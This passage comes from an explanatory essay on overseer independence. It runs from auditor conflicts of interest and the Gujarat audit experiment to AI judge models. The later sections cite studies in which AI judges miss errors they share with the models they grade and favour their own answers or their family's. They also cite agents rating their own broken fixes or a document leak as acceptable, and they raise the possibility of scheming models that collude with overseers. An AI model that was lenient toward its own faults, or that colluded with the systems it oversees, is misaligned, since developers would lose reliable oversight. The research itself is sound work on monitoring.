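In the third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received a flat fee. Some agents never met their principals, some sat beside them, and some spent a few minutes getting to know them. The sellers' agents still gave higher private estimates than the buyers' agents, $16.5 million compared with $11.3 million, and closer contact did not significantly widen the gap. When offered a bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, 57% of agents took it, but only 25% of estimates were that close.

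These experiments show that taking a side can distort a judgment that people are trying to get right. They are weaker evidence about how much a fee distorts an audit. The prize for accuracy was small, nobody faced punishment, and the agents in the last two experiments began as advocates, which auditors are not supposed to be. Some may also have wanted their private estimates to match what they had already said in public.

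If the theory is right, DeAngelo's two factors are harder to separate than they look. A calculating auditor finds the fault and hides it, which lowers the chance of reporting, while an auditor with an unconscious bias sees nothing wrong in the same evidence, which lowers the chance of detection. From outside, the bias looks like a lack of skill, and a company might respond by hiring a more experienced auditor with the same bias.

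### Penalties and disclosure

Which remedies work depends largely on whether an auditor knowingly approves false accounts or is biased without realizing it. A heavier penalty deters an auditor who knows the accounts are wrong, but it has little direct effect on one who believes they are right and so expects no penalty. It could still help indirectly, by giving the firm a reason to have someone with no ties to the client review the work. But that reviewer needs real authority. Andersen had an internal Professional Standards Group for this purpose, and the firm's leaders overruled its recommendations on Enron.

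Disclosure works on a calculating auditor because investors who know that the auditor earns large consulting fees from the client can give the opinion less weight. A lenient opinion is then worth less to the client, which has more reason to want an independent auditor. When the bias is unconscious, readers still need to know how much to discount the opinion, but the auditor can't tell them. The agents in the second experiment could have disclosed only about an eighth of the gap between them. Moore and colleagues also cite evidence that advice sways people even when they know the adviser has a motive to mislead them, and that some advisers give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict.

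They therefore wanted to change who controls the auditor. Under their proposal, a company's audit committee, rather than its managers, would choose the auditor. The company couldn't dismiss the auditor during a fixed term of perhaps five years, after which a different firm would take over. Auditors would sell no other services to the company and could not take jobs there. They also discuss an idea from the accounting scholar Joshua Ronen, in which companies would buy insurance against losses from false accounts and the insurer would hire the auditor. The insurer would want to know about any faults in the accounts because it would have to pay for the resulting losses.

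### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a large field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed who controlled the auditor. Since 1996, industrial plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

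The system had safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But both plants and auditors said that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). The payments that plants reported averaged about 24,000 rupees, while taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a fuller report on the project, adds that several of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business because they couldn't do accurate work at a profit.

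The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
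- Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

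Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants in the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking too good.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
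| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so more skilled auditors don't explain the drop.

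About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. The estimate depends partly on very high readings from a few plants in the old system. Capping those readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the readings were genuine.

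The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters. The regulator's own records suggest that only the dirtiest plants had much to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. If the regulator had ignored the reports, better auditing might not have reduced pollution at all.

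### Why the parts are hard to separate

All the plants in the new system got every part of the reform, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Testing the parts separately would have required many more plants. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some parts would have worked alone. Without back-checks, auditors could have kept the higher fee and continued to invent readings, or passed some of the fee to the plant. Without random assignment, auditors could still have won business by being known as lenient. And a randomly assigned auditor on the old fee could not have afforded to do the work.

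The bonus is a partial exception because it began a year after the rest. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped at the start of the second by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Auditors seem to have become more honest once they were paid for accuracy. But the researchers hadn't randomised the timing, and they had just shown auditors how the accuracy formula scored their first-year readings, which could also have affected what the auditors reported.

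Extra inspections alone achieved less. In another part of the project, the regulator increased its own inspections of randomly chosen plants from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year. These plants received more warnings and citations, but not significantly more of the costly penalties. Duflo and colleagues reported preliminary results in which pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance.

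It seems much more likely that Gujarat's auditors misreported deliberately than that they were unconsciously biased. They reported readings for samples that nobody took, and the same audit firms reported differently at the same time depending on who paid them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that new incentives can correct deliberate misreporting. It is weaker evidence about honest auditors interpreting ambiguous accounts, because the back-checkers could compare each report with a pollution reading, and accounting judgments often can't be checked against a measurement.

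Gujarat's regulator adopted much of the package. It approved random allocation, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and put them in place in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a nonprofit that helped fund the study. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results cover only two years, and that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Whether company audits are as bad

Financial auditors in rich countries face lawsuits and have valuable reputations, and they probably do much better than auditors did under Gujarat's old system. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) conclude that US audit opinions are extremely accurate, even though government-mandated inspections had recently found deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined. They estimate that the market value lost when companies disclosed material errors in past accounts was about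 $25 for every $100,000 of average annual market value.

A deficient audit can still reach the right opinion, since most companies' accounts may be sound. Accurate opinions are therefore weak evidence of good auditing. If 97% of companies have sound accounts, an auditor who approves them all without looking will be right 97% of the time. The estimate of lost value also leaves out undiscovered errors. Still, the figures suggest that undetected bias isn't causing frequent large losses, which matters when deciding how much a reform should cost.

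This disagreement is old. After the 2006 paper, the accounting researcher Mark Nelson argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied that doing nothing was the greater risk.

### Credit ratings

A company that sells bonds often pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. This gives the agency a reason to rate it generously, though a generous rating may also be an honest mistake. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that help distinguish between these explanations.

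In 2011, John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared two teams at one credit rating agency. Both teams judged collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by a pool of loans or other debts. One team, which was closer to the business side, assigned the ratings, and the other monitored them. The monitoring team was more accurate, and the differences between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency had the knowledge to give better ratings, so lack of expertise can't fully explain the inaccurate ones.

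The same year, Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Different methods could more easily explain a constant gap than one that grew with the money involved. The investor-paid agency is an imperfect benchmark, because investors who already own a bond may not want it downgraded.

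In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required companies to pay upfront, so a company could no longer withhold the fee after seeing a bad rating. But it could still take its next bond to another agency, so the agencies still had the larger incentive to give favorable ratings.

### Compulsory rotation

Rotating auditors is meant to stop a borderline decision from leading to a cover-up. A new auditor has no earlier approvals to defend, and an auditor who knows that a rival will soon inspect the same books has more reason to be careful. Since 2002, US law has required only the lead partner to change every five years, and the replacement can come from the same firm. Three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of rotating the firm itself.

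The main drawback of compulsory rotation is the loss of expertise. A new auditor has to learn the client's business and books, and may miss faults that the previous one would have found. Moore and colleagues cite several studies in which audit quality declined as the relationship lengthened, but acknowledge that research on compulsory rotation itself was mixed. Studies of tenure can also be misleading, because clients and auditors choose how long to stay together.

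DeAngelo's formula shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose a new auditor finds 50% of faults in its first year, 60% in its second and 70% from then on. It reports 90% of the faults it finds in the first year, and that rate falls by 5 percentage points a year as the auditor grows closer to the client. The middle column of the table gives the average audit quality. The last column assumes that the client always picks a lenient auditor that reports 60% of faults from the start.

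| Years before the auditor changes | Someone else assigns the auditor | The client picks a lenient one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 30% |
| 4 | 51% | 38% |
| 10 | 45% | 40% |

With these invented numbers, changing auditors every four years is best when someone other than the client assigns them. Changing every year loses so much expertise that it is no better than changing every ten. If the client chooses, rotation only makes things worse, because each change loses expertise and brings in another lenient auditor. Gujarat's old system had this weakness because it limited auditors to three years at a plant but let the plant pick the replacement. False reports were common. Where auditors need longer to learn a client's books, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for more than a year at a time.

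### Choosing and replacing a judge model

A team can end up with a lenient judge model through selection alone, even though the judge earns no fees and has no client to lose. Suppose a team tries five judges that miss 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of serious faults. The team doesn't know these rates, only how often each judge rejects its model's work. It decides that the strict judges are oversensitive and keeps the one that rejects least. If all five raise equally few false alarms, that judge will be the one that misses 50% of serious faults, compared with an average of 30% across the five.

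The developer may have a good reason to drop a judge, since some judges reject good work. It can check by testing the candidate judges on outputs whose quality it already knows. It should do this before anyone sees how they rate the new model, and someone who doesn't gain from the model's release should choose the judges. Anthropic trained Mythos 5.1 and also chose the models that judged it, like a client that picks its own auditor. This doesn't show that Anthropic chose them for leniency.

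Replacing a judge is also much easier than replacing an auditor. When a company dismisses its auditor, investors can see a new name on the next opinion. A developer can change the judge's instructions, lower the passing score or switch to another model in an afternoon, and outsiders will see only the final verdict. A record of every judge used and its verdict would let them see when a developer had shopped for a favorable one.

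A developer who gets an unwelcome verdict may be able to get a favorable one by rerunning the same judge. Suppose a judge rejects a certain bad output 70% of the time, independently on each run. If the developer runs it up to three times and accepts the first approval, the output will pass with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, compared with 30% for a single run. Deciding the number of runs in advance and counting every verdict would prevent this.

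DeAngelo's two factors are easier to measure in a judge model than in an accounting firm. Many judge models write out their reasoning before giving a score, so a developer can test them on outputs with known faults and count how often the reasoning mentions the fault and how often the score reflects it. A judge that often identifies faults but passes the work anyway needs a different remedy from one that never identifies them. These counts are approximate because a model's written reasoning can leave out things that affected its verdict.

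Developers could also repeat the first experiment by Moore and colleagues with a judge model. They would show it the same borderline work many times, telling it in half the runs that it worked for the team that built the model and in the other half that it worked for a customer deciding whether to buy it. If the approval rate differed between the two halves, the judge's standard would depend partly on whom it thought it was working for, even though nobody was paying it.

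## Errors and preferences that overseer and overseen have in common

An overseer with no stake in the work it checks and every reason to report what it finds may still approve bad work because it makes the same mistakes as the overseen. Changing its pay or who appoints it would not help, since it doesn't know that anything is wrong.

### Why more faults escape than the averages suggest

Suppose a model's work contains a fault in 10% of cases, and its overseer misses 30% of faults. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that 3% of cases end with an undetected fault. This estimate is correct only if the overseer is no more likely to miss a fault in the cases where the model tends to produce one.

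Let b(x) be the chance that the model produces a fault in case x, and t(x) the chance that the overseer misses the fault if it is there. If the two err independently within any single case, a fault escapes in that case with probability b(x) × t(x). Averaging over all cases gives

P(escape) = E[b × t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t).

The last step uses the definition of covariance, which is positive when b and t tend to be high in the same cases. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard.

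| Cases | Fault rate | Overseer's miss rate | Cases with an escaped fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Hard half | 18% | 50% | 9% |
| Average | 10% | 30% | 4.6% |

In each half, the fault rate differs from its average by 8 percentage points and the miss rate differs from its average by 20, both in the same direction, so the covariance is 0.08 × 0.20 = 1.6%. Adding this to the 3% gives an undetected fault rate of 4.6%. The coincident-failure ratio is 4.6 / 3, or about 1.5. Of 1,000 outputs, 46 contain an undetected fault, and 45 of those are in the hard half.

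Eckhardt and Lee used this reasoning in 1985 to show that programmers who never communicate will still write programs that fail together, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem applies it to a builder and its verifier, and argues that a shared lineage makes the covariance larger. The covariance can also be negative. If the overseer in the example missed 50% of faults in the easy cases and 10% in the hard ones, a fault would escape in only 1.4% of cases.

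A developer can estimate the ratio by dividing the share of the model's own faults that the overseer misses by the share it misses of faults planted without reference to the model. In the example, the overseer misses 46% of the model's faults and would miss 30% of faults planted evenly across the cases, which again gives about 1.5. The planted faults have to be as subtle as the real ones, or the estimate will be misleading.

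A ratio of 1 doesn't mean that the overseer is good, because an overseer that approves everything misses all the faults of both kinds and also has a ratio of 1. The ratio also can't exceed 1 divided by the average miss rate, so it is at most 1.25 for an overseer that misses 80% of planted faults. Developers therefore need to look at the escape rate as well.

The formula may still be too optimistic because it assumes that, within a single case, the overseer's errors don't depend on what the model did. But an overseer that reads the model's explanation may be persuaded by the same bad argument that produced the fault.

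### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote on each output. To test this, Knight and Leveson in 1986 had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides, from a set of radar points, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programmers worked from the same specification and did not communicate. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

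In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, this time with AI agents writing the programs. They used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, which gave 69 combinations. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case entry test as in the original experiment.

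More than half of the 48 programs written by agent systems made no mistakes on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Among the 21 programs that failed, 121 of the 210 possible pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The share was 65% for pairs written by the same agent system and 55% for pairs written by different ones, so using different systems reduced this overlap only a little.

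Most of the shared failures came from one error. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them, and the program wrongly reports that they don't fit. The entry test was unlikely to reveal this error. A program that fails on 419 of a million inputs, as the worst groups did, has only about an 8% chance of failing any of 200 random tests. However, none of the programs that OpenAI's Codex contributed failed in the main test.

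Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of the single-program failures. Voting was less effective against the shared error, because two programs that had it would outvote a third that was right.

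The experiment used only one specification, and agents might share fewer mistakes on others. But it shows how models from several companies can make the same error without copying one another, since they all read the same text and took the same tempting shortcut. An overseer that checked the circle calculation by redoing it might well take that shortcut too.

### How often language models make the same mistake

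Multiple-choice questions let researchers check how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) does this for two large sets of published results. In the first, 349 models answered 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. In the second, which covered 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

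Comparing two models' shared errors with what random guessing would produce overstates how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and even unrelated models would often pick the same one. The answer key may also contain errors, and two models that both answer such a question correctly would count as sharing a mistake.

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the first set of questions and 2 on the second. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on the first set. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they had nothing obvious in common. On the second set, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with 5 or 6 points more agreement, over twice the effect of sharing a company. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this, since they make up a growing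 share of a model's apparent mistakes as it improves.

Models with unrelated names can also make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Someone who used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing on these questions.

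A similar pattern appeared when 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, a task with no answer key. The differences between the models' ratings and human ratings were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for models from different companies. This figure overstates how much the models err together, because an error in a human rating makes every model seem to err in the same direction.

A judge that grades answers by comparing them with its own gives credit for mistakes it shares with the model being graded. Suppose the judge would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and it grades a weaker model that answers 60 correctly. Both are wrong on 15 questions, and on 9 of those they give the same wrong answer. The judge gives credit for those 9 and for the 55 questions both answer correctly, so the weaker model scores 64 instead of 60. A stronger model tends to lose marks, because the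 judge rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong itself. Kim and colleagues found both effects when they used models as judges this way, and scores were often inflated more for models from the judge's own company.

One recommendation is to check every pairing of judge and model against known answers, which limits how much human work a judge can save. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reports a 2025 result by Dorner and others that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting for the judge's bias can't reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

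### A measure of similarity

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. To measure similarity properly, one has to remove the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, do this with

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

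Expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would give the same answer if their mistakes were unrelated. If both answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, they will both be right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 1.3% of the time, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 78% of questions, κ is (0.78 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.37. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also captures similarity between models that favor the same options with different confidence.

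Goel and colleagues tested whether judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Nine judge models decided whether free-text answers from other models were correct, without seeing the right answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model.

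All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still positive for every judge, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. Shared errors could produce this correlation even if the judges had no preference for familiar work. A judge that makes the same error as a model will mark the model's wrong answer as correct, and this happens more often with models that share more of its errors.

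In a second set of experiments, small models labelled data for training larger ones, and the larger models improved less on tasks where the two made similar mistakes. This pattern was weaker but still present after Goel and colleagues accounted for the difference in accuracy between the two models. On average, the larger models started at 75.1% accuracy, the small models were 4.1 points better, and training raised the larger models' accuracy by 7.4 points.

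Finally, they compared 130 models of different capability, always pairing models from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. If the trend continues, models will tend to share more of their remaining errors as those errors become harder for people to spot. The study can't show that similarity caused the higher scores, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar without making it worse.

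### Nine judges and two effective votes

Developers often use a panel of judge models, assuming that if one makes an error, the others will outvote it. Kohli measured how much independent information a panel of nine models from seven families contains. The panel's main task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

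For each judge, Kohli recorded which of 1,000 items it got wrong, and then calculated the correlation between every pair of these records. The average was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of votes, where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

The average of these nine votes is as variable as the average of 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent votes can never exceed 1/φ, about 2.6 here.

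The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the nine judges had made errors independently at their individual rates, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, so a principal could not have treated them as near-certain.

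Some items are hard for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's account. Kohli grouped items by how much the human annotators disagreed and found that this explained only 7% of the shortfall, or about 14% with finer groups. Most of the correlation therefore doesn't seem to come from questions that people find difficult, but it may still come from questions that language models find difficult, which may be different.

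Changing the instructions made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94. It was 2.35 and 2.48 on two other sets of similar items, and 1.99 when judges chose the better of two responses. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, except for one unstable method that did better on one set of items but worse than a simple majority on another.

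Using models from several companies also helped less than one might expect. Judges from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to be wrong on the same items.

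These results are less discouraging than they may seem, for two reasons. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, where the majority answer may not be the only reasonable one. On items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was worth 2.67 votes. Developers also usually can't know in advance which judge is best, so a panel that matches the best judge is more useful than it sounds.

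*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure on a practical task. At Amazon, 21 judges, made from seven models with three prompts each, decided whether product descriptions supported claims such as "colour: silver". Their average error correlation was 0.36, which makes them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The within-family figure compares the same model under different prompts, so it is only weak evidence of how much two different models from one company have in common.

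The panel in this study was right about 95% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. Three judges from three model families averaged 91.8%, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%, so even a modest difference in correlation was useful. The comparison somewhat favours the panel, because Scarinci and colleagues accepted most of the reference labels without human review when the panel agreed with them. An expert who later checked 400 of those labels overturned 12, but none of the 100 on which all 21 judges had agreed.

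Shared errors also undermine a common way of spotting bad judges. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) gives each judge more weight the more it agrees with the rest of the panel. This removes a judge that answers at random, and the paper reports that the weighting almost exactly recovered the correct ranking of 13 models. But if eight of nine judges share a mistake, the ninth loses weight for disagreeing with them, even though it is right. The method works well for ranking models if most judges are roughly right about most answers, but it is less suited to finding a fault that most of them overlook.

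Nearly all of these measurements rely on questions with known answers, since otherwise nobody could tell whether two models were both wrong. The overseer of an AI agent may instead read hours of logs and decide whether an unusual action was justified. Kohli notes that correlations could differ for open-ended work or code review. They might be lower because models can go wrong in more ways, or higher if the models learned the same idea of what counts as acceptable.

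### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it oversees approves the wrong answer as correct. A judge may also rate an answer more highly because it resembles what the judge would have written, even if another answer is better. Researchers call this self-preference when the judge wrote the answer, and family preference when a related model did.

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so counting how often it does so doesn't measure bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how different judges rank the same answer. Eight recent models each answered 620 questions that practising physicians had asked. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order and without names. For every answer, the researchers compared the rank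 given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven.

| Judge | Places closer to first for own answers | Score difference for own answers (out of 5) | Share of rival answers ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
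| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The last column can obscure this bias. Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own answer above only 18.8% of its rivals, but the other judges ranked its answers even lower. Claude Opus 5 nearly always put its own answer first, but the other judges already placed it about second on average, so its measured effect could hardly have been larger than 0.97, however biased it was.

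When favouritism was measured by score, half of the judges showed almost none or gave their own answers lower marks than other judges did. This is partly because judges use the scale differently. A strict judge may give its own answer 3 out of 5 and every other answer 2, while a generous judge gives them all 4. The strict judge then seems to mark itself down, even though it ranked its own answer first. Comparing ranks avoids this problem, but scores still matter if a developer approves every answer above a fixed score.

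Removing the scoring criteria left the average effect about the same, at 1.26 places, though for Qwen 3.8 27B it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The average effect was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, in a second task where the models held simulated consultations with a patient. Showing the judges who wrote each answer reduced the effect slightly, by 0.09 places. Hiding the author's name therefore offers little protection, probably because the judges respond to something in the text itself.

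Comparing judges on the same answer rules out differences in answer quality, but it can't show which judge is right. A model that puts drug interactions first in its answers may also value them more as a judge, and physicians might agree with it. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so the size of the preference is clearer than the harm it does. Tasks with checkable answers can show whether a judge is right. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of such tasks, in which self-preference led to wrong verdicts mostly when the judge's own answer was wrong.

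### Judges that favour their relatives

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested for family preference among four families of open models, without letting any judge grade its own answers. Each judge saw answers from two families and picked the better one. The researchers then calculated the share of comparisons that each family won under each judge.

A simple way to measure favouritism is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By this measure, the Qwen judge looks strongly biased, since it gave Qwen 62.0% and the other families 46.0% on average, a gap of 16 points. The Yi judge looks fair, since it gave Yi 49.7% and the others 50.1%.

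But Qwen's answers were better than Yi's. The other three judges gave Qwen 54.4% on average and Yi 42.1%. Relative to those averages, each of the two judges favoured its own family by 7.6 points. The first method had mostly measured the quality of the answers, so it made Qwen's judge look biased and hid the bias of Yi's judge.

With the corrected method, all four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The effect didn't shrink when Awuni and colleagues accounted for human verdicts on a sample of the comparisons, but the two annotators who gave those verdicts agreed on only two thirds of the items they labelled.

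Familiar wording may explain much of the preference. Language models assign probabilities to the next piece of text, and on average a judge gave each piece about twice the probability when a model from its own family had written it. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this, the preference was 61% smaller. That doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference, because models from one family could share both a writing style and criteria for a good answer.

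The order of the answers caused a larger problem than model family did. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges changed their verdict in 55.4% of cases, so the researchers averaged the results from both orders to remove this effect. A developer who ran each comparison only once could easily mistake an unstable judge for a partial one, or miss a real preference in the noise.

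### Models trained on the judge's outputs

A judge can also favour a model from a different company if that model was trained on the judge's answers. Suppose a developer trains model B on 100,000 example answers written by model A, then uses A to compare B's answers with model C's. A may prefer B's answers because B has learned to write as A does. Researchers call this preference leakage. According to Apartsin and Aperstein, earlier work found that judges gave inflated scores when they shared a model, lineage or vendor family with the source of the answers.

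Their own system prevents a model from judging answers from its own vendor. This deals with self-preference and most family preference, but it can't rule out leakage, because one vendor's model may have learned from another's outputs. To check for that directly, a principal would need to know who wrote the training data, which developers don't always disclose. The principal could instead look for signs of leakage in the verdicts. If A ranks B's answers well above where unrelated judges rank the same answers, A and B may have a common source, even if they come from different vendors.

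### Leniency toward actions already taken

In the studies above, the judge read finished work in a new conversation. Many coding agents instead review their work in the same conversation where they produced it. Khullar and colleagues tested whether this makes a difference by asking ten models from three developers to assess the same actions under two conditions. Each action appeared either in a message from the user or as something the model had just done itself.

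In one test, models fixed bugs in real software and rated whether each fix was correct. When the fixes appeared in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working fix got a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model rated its own fix in the same response, and to 92% when it did so in the next turn. Ratings rose most for broken fixes, so the models lost accuracy where a check was most needed.

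In another test, the researchers hid instructions in the code that led models to write insecure fixes. One model became five times more likely to approve such a fix when it appeared as the model's own work. In a simulation involving confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just sent the documents itself. Giving one model more room to reason had no consistent effect.

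Some models did not show the effect in some settings. In the bug-fixing test, it was small or absent when the researchers placed another model's fix in the model's own earlier turn and had the model rate it. Telling a model that it had written a piece of code usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of 10.

Developers mostly test their monitors on a fixed set of examples written by a person or another model. In the bug-fixing test, the monitor's accuracy on such examples was 99% in every format, so a developer using only them would have had no warning of the drop to 89%. This result also suggests that Anthropic's test for favouritism, which changed only the stated author of a transcript, could have missed most of any favouritism that depends on the text or the setting.

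Reviewing each action in a new conversation avoids most of this leniency, but the reviewer has to read the material again. A new conversation wouldn't remove the self-preference that Ansari and colleagues found, since their judges already worked in new conversations. Khullar and colleagues also used short tasks, and they don't know how strong the effect would be after an agent has worked for many hours.

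### Telling a shared mistake from a shared goal

Two models that share a blind spot can look much like two models that protect each other. In both cases, the overseer approves the overseen's faults more often than faults from other sources, and the coincident-failure ratio is above 1. Khullar and colleagues point out that the leniency they found resembles what researchers fear from scheming models, which would deliberately deceive their developers. But it appeared in models that were very unlikely to be scheming. Leniency is therefore only weak evidence of collusion, and an overseer may still be lenient when collusion has been ruled out.

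A developer can narrow down why the overseer misses 46% of a model's own faults by copying those faults into similar work by an unrelated author. If the overseer still misses 46%, it probably can't recognise faults of that kind, whoever makes them, and rewarding it for honesty wouldn't help. If it now misses only 30%, something about the original work, rather than the faults themselves, made it lenient.

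The overseer may still be lenient without any harmful intent, for example because the phrasing is familiar. The developer can test this by having a third model reword the original work without changing what it does. If the overseer is just as lenient toward the reworded version, the developer can then vary what the overseer believes about the author and about what a rejection would lead to.

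## Giving the overseer an opposed objective

An overseer trained to maximize the same score as the model it oversees has no incentive to look for faults that the score rewards. A developer can create that incentive by rewarding the overseer for the faults it finds.

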